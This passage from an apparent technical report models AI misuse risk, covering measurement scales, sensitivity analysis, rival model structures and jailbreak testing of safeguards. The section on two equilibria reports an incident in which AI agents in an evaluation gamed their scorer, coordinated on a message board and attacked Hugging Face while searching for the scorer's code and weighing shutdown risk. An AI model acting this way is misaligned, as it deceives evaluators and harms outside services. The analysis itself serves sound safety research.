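Of the assumptions in the table, only the entry rule produces a jump. The others move, create or remove the point at which a smooth curve meets a limit. A developer worried about sudden failure should therefore focus mainly on what makes attackers decide to act and whether one attacker's success helps the next.

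### Changing the scale

The results above use *x*, but an evaluator might plot the same models by *q*, their success rate on a single step, which is the kind of figure a benchmark reports. Another might use the odds of success, e^*x*, which run from 1 to about 55 and stretch out the top of the range much as task length does.

For attackers who keep pace, these choices greatly change the shape of the curve. If capability is measured in *x*, the last unit adds somewhat less risk than the first (0.64 percentage points against 0.89). If it is measured in *q*, the curve is nearly six times as steep over the last step as over the first, and if it is measured in odds, the curve is only about 1/28 as steep. An evaluator using *q* would report that risk is accelerating, while one using odds would report that it has almost stopped growing.

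They would still agree about the threshold, because the same model is the first to exceed the limit on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. That model is at *x* = 0.97, scores 72.5% on each step and has odds of 2.6 to 1. Fixed attackers stay below 1% on all of these scales.

The choice of scale does matter for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has measured the risk only at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and draws a straight line through the two results to predict the risk at *x* = 4. The prediction is 3.7% in units of *x*, 2.0% in units of *q* and 28% in units of odds. The true figure in the model is 4.6%. A forecaster who is unsure of the right scale should try several and report how far the answers differ.

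### Varying one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output depends on its uncertain inputs. The simplest method changes one input and holds the rest constant. The table does this for attackers who keep pace, with no physical step at the outset.

| Input | Range | Risk at *x* = 2 | Risk at *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion at *x* = 0 | 2.5% to 10% | 1.3% to 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.1% |
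| Number of steps after evasion | 8 to 3 | 1.8% to 3.4% | 4.3% to 4.7% |
| Success at a physical step | 10% to 100% | 0.27% to 2.7% | 0.46% to 4.6% |
| Change in log-odds of evasion, *s* | −1 to +1 | 0.37% to 15% | 0.09% to 68% |

The number of steps in a real attack takes a lot of work to establish, but it hardly matters by *x* = 4. The effect of capability on evasion matters most.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that varying an input across its full range can also reveal thresholds. But varying one input at a time can miss the combined effect of several. For fixed attackers, risk peaks at 0.43%. Raising the initial chance of evasion from 5% to 10% lifts the peak to 0.89%, and cutting the number of steps from five to four lifts it to 0.55%. Neither change alone brings the peak to the 1% limit, but together they raise it to 1.1%, and risk passes the limit at about *x* =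 0.6. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) uses a flood-risk model to illustrate how varying one parameter at a time can miss potentially important interactions.

### Varying everything together

The usual remedy is to give every input a probability distribution, draw many combinations and work out how much of the variance in the result each input explains. The standard measures are called Sobol' indices. For an output *Y* and an input *X*ᵢ, the first-order index is

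*S*ᵢ = Var(mean of *Y* given *X*ᵢ)/Var(*Y*)

This is the share of the variance that comes from *X*ᵢ alone. The total index also counts every interaction that involves *X*ᵢ:

*T*ᵢ = 1 − Var(mean of *Y* given all inputs except *X*ᵢ)/Var(*Y*)

A simple case can be calculated exactly. At *x* = 2, suppose the three kinds of attacker are equally likely, and the physical step's success rate is equally likely to be 10% or 100%. The kind of attacker alone explains 44% of the variance in risk, the physical step alone 26%, and their interaction the remaining 30%. The interaction is large because the physical step removes far more risk when there is more to remove. The total indices are 74% and 56%, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

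The shares change with capability. *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) calculates the indices at a series of times to follow such changes, and an analyst can do the same here at a series of values of *x*. At *x* = 0, the kind of attacker explains nothing, since evasion is 5% in every case. By *x* = 4, it explains 48% on its own. An analyst who used today's models to decide which inputs to study could therefore neglect the one that will matter most. To focus on the threshold, the analyst can calculate the indices for the highest risk between *x* = 0 and *x* = 4, or for whether risk ever passes the limit.

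Total indices can also simplify a model. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains that an input with a small total index can be set to any reasonable constant. Murray and colleagues used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, for their nine cyberattack models. Their uncertainty analysis used a related measure that compares whole distributions, not only variances. The four risk factors (attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage) contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk, so learning any one of them exactly would not reduce that uncertainty much.

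*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) points out that someone has to choose the input distributions before variance shares can be calculated. If the attacker in the example has an 80% chance of being the fixed kind and a 10% chance of being each of the other two, the share explained by the physical step alone falls from 26% to 8%, though the step itself is unchanged. When evidence is thin, a precise-looking share may mostly reflect a guess about the attackers.

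### Comparing rival structures

Both methods vary the numbers in a model but keep its equations. A third kind of test changes the equations, for instance by letting attackers decide whether to enter, adding an open-weight substitute or allowing jailbreaks to spread.

Comparing model structures matters most for the question of a threshold, because a structure can rule one out whatever the inputs. As long as the number of attempts grows smoothly, no choice of *s*, initial evasion or number of steps can make total risk jump. An analyst who drew a million random sets of these inputs would get only smooth curves, and might conclude with great confidence that sudden failure is impossible. Adding the entry rule makes sudden failure possible without changing any of the original inputs.

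Published models have the same problem. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, and leave out *E*, the chance of evading safeguards. They justify this by noting that even leading AI models could still be jailbroken, and suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. This is reasonable for estimating what unguarded AI could do, but without *E*, no sensitivity analysis of their models can show whether better AI makes safeguards stronger or weaker.

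Averaging the rival structures can mislead. With equal weights, the three kinds of attacker give an average risk of 6.0% at *x* = 2, which is not the risk for any one of them. The average also hides that one of the three never passes the limit. It is more useful to report each structure separately, say which ones cross the limit and identify the assumption responsible.

### One added assumption, two equilibria

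Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, works through a parallel case in which AI agents acted on their own. It is not evidence about people misusing a model, but it shows how much difference a single structural assumption can make.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation found a shared message board, and 684 of them then attacked Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. But they believed the scorer would check how they got those answers, and most of those who joined the attack at its peak were looking for the scorer's code or information about it.

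A mean field game describes many interchangeable agents, each responding to what the population does as a whole. In this one, an agent gains from attacking when

π(ψ + ε*aM*) > (1 − π)η

Here π is the probability the agents assign to the scorer checking. ψ is the rate at which a lone attacker can fix its own record, and ε*aM* is the extra benefit from a collective search for a fix, which grows with the number *M* of agents on the board. η is the perceived risk of being shut down. With ψ = 1, η = 0.5 and no collective benefit, attacking is worthwhile only if the agents think the chance of a check is greater than one in three.

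In the basic version, each extra attacker usually makes waiting more attractive, because a general fix would help everyone and more attackers would find it sooner. Graber solved the game from two starting points, one with nobody attacking and one with everybody on the board attacking. For each of the 4,236 combinations of settings, both led to the same equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. However, only 3,454 of these combinations are counted as converged in the paper's later comparison with the incident, so the result is a little less secure than it first appears.

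Graber then added one assumption, that attackers can make a public discovery which makes attacking more effective for everyone. With more attackers, the discovery comes sooner, which gives others more reason to attack. The two starting points led to different equilibria at 672 of 7,376 combinations, or 9.1%. The share was 16.3% among combinations where the discovery could make a difference. In one example with a simplified population, either nobody attacked or 70% did.

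The 9.1% is a share of the settings that Graber chose to search, not the probability that a real population has two equilibria. It may also be too high. The calculation divides time into one-hour steps, and when Graber used shorter steps for the solutions that best matched the incident, several of the equilibria with widespread attacks disappeared. The example with the simplified population still had two equilibria with shorter steps, so the phenomenon is not purely a numerical error. But it depends on who searches, since no second equilibrium appeared at any of 1,584 combinations when every agent on the board, not just the attackers, could make the discovery.

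With two equilibria, the conditions that start an attack differ from those that sustain it. The prospect of a discovery does not make the first agent attack sooner, because nobody is searching while nobody attacks. But once an attack has begun, it can continue at levels of belief too low to have started it. The jailbreak-sharing example has the same property for the same reason, so a test run while nobody is attacking measures only the conditions for starting an attack.

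The incident itself does not show that this feedback was at work. The share of agents on the board who were attacking stayed near 22% for 32 hours, then rose to about 92% in roughly 13 hours, which looks like the result of a feedback loop. But the version with the added assumption fitted the record hardly better than the basic one, and both fitted worse than an S-shaped curve with three parameters and no mechanism. The fit improved substantially only when Graber took the dates of the discoveries from the record and let the agents' beliefs differ. On this account, news of each discovery reached many agents at once and pushed those who were close to their individual thresholds over them.

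### What could tell the cases apart

Counts of actual harm are a poor way to tell whether attackers are falling behind, keeping pace or gaining. In the small model with doubling attempts, the chance of a year with no successful attack at *x* = 1 is 92% if attackers stay fixed, 81% if they keep pace and 59% if they gain. Such a year is the most likely outcome in every case, even though the risks already differ widely.

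Tests of the safeguards are much more informative, because testers can make as many attempts as their resources allow. Among 500 independent attempts at *x* = 1, about 9 or 10 should succeed if attackers stay fixed, 25 if they keep pace and 63 if they gain. With only 100 attempts, the expected numbers are about 2, 5 and 13, and the first two are hard to tell apart. Real attempts are also rarely independent, since one universal jailbreak can make hundreds of them succeed together. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of separate searches for a jailbreak than to the number of attempts.

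Each new model would need two tests, one with the same attack tools as the year before and one with the best tools that attackers can now get. The first test shows how the safeguards have changed, and the difference between the two results shows how the attackers have changed. Only the second test gives the *s* that determines the threshold. Testers would also have to record the developer's spending on safeguards, since *s* depends on that too.

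The results of Panfilov and colleagues fit the first two cases but do not show which of the three describes real attackers. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that attackers' AI tools are closer to keeping pace than to standing still, though tools are only part of an attacker's skill. For biological misuse, the UK AI Security Institute has recorded rising jailbreak times at some companies, which suggests that attackers are falling behind there. Investment in safeguards is a likely cause.

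The data are much less informative about entry. To distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise, researchers would need weekly counts of serious attempts before and after each major release, including attempts that safeguards blocked. Developers hold most of these records and publish mainly selected cases. Even a clear jump would not show whether attackers were encouraging each other or had all responded to the same release. Researchers could test this by tracking attempts after the developer fixes the weakness that set off the surge. Attempts should fall back to their earlier level if attackers were only responding to that weakness, but would stay high if they had been sharing methods that still work.
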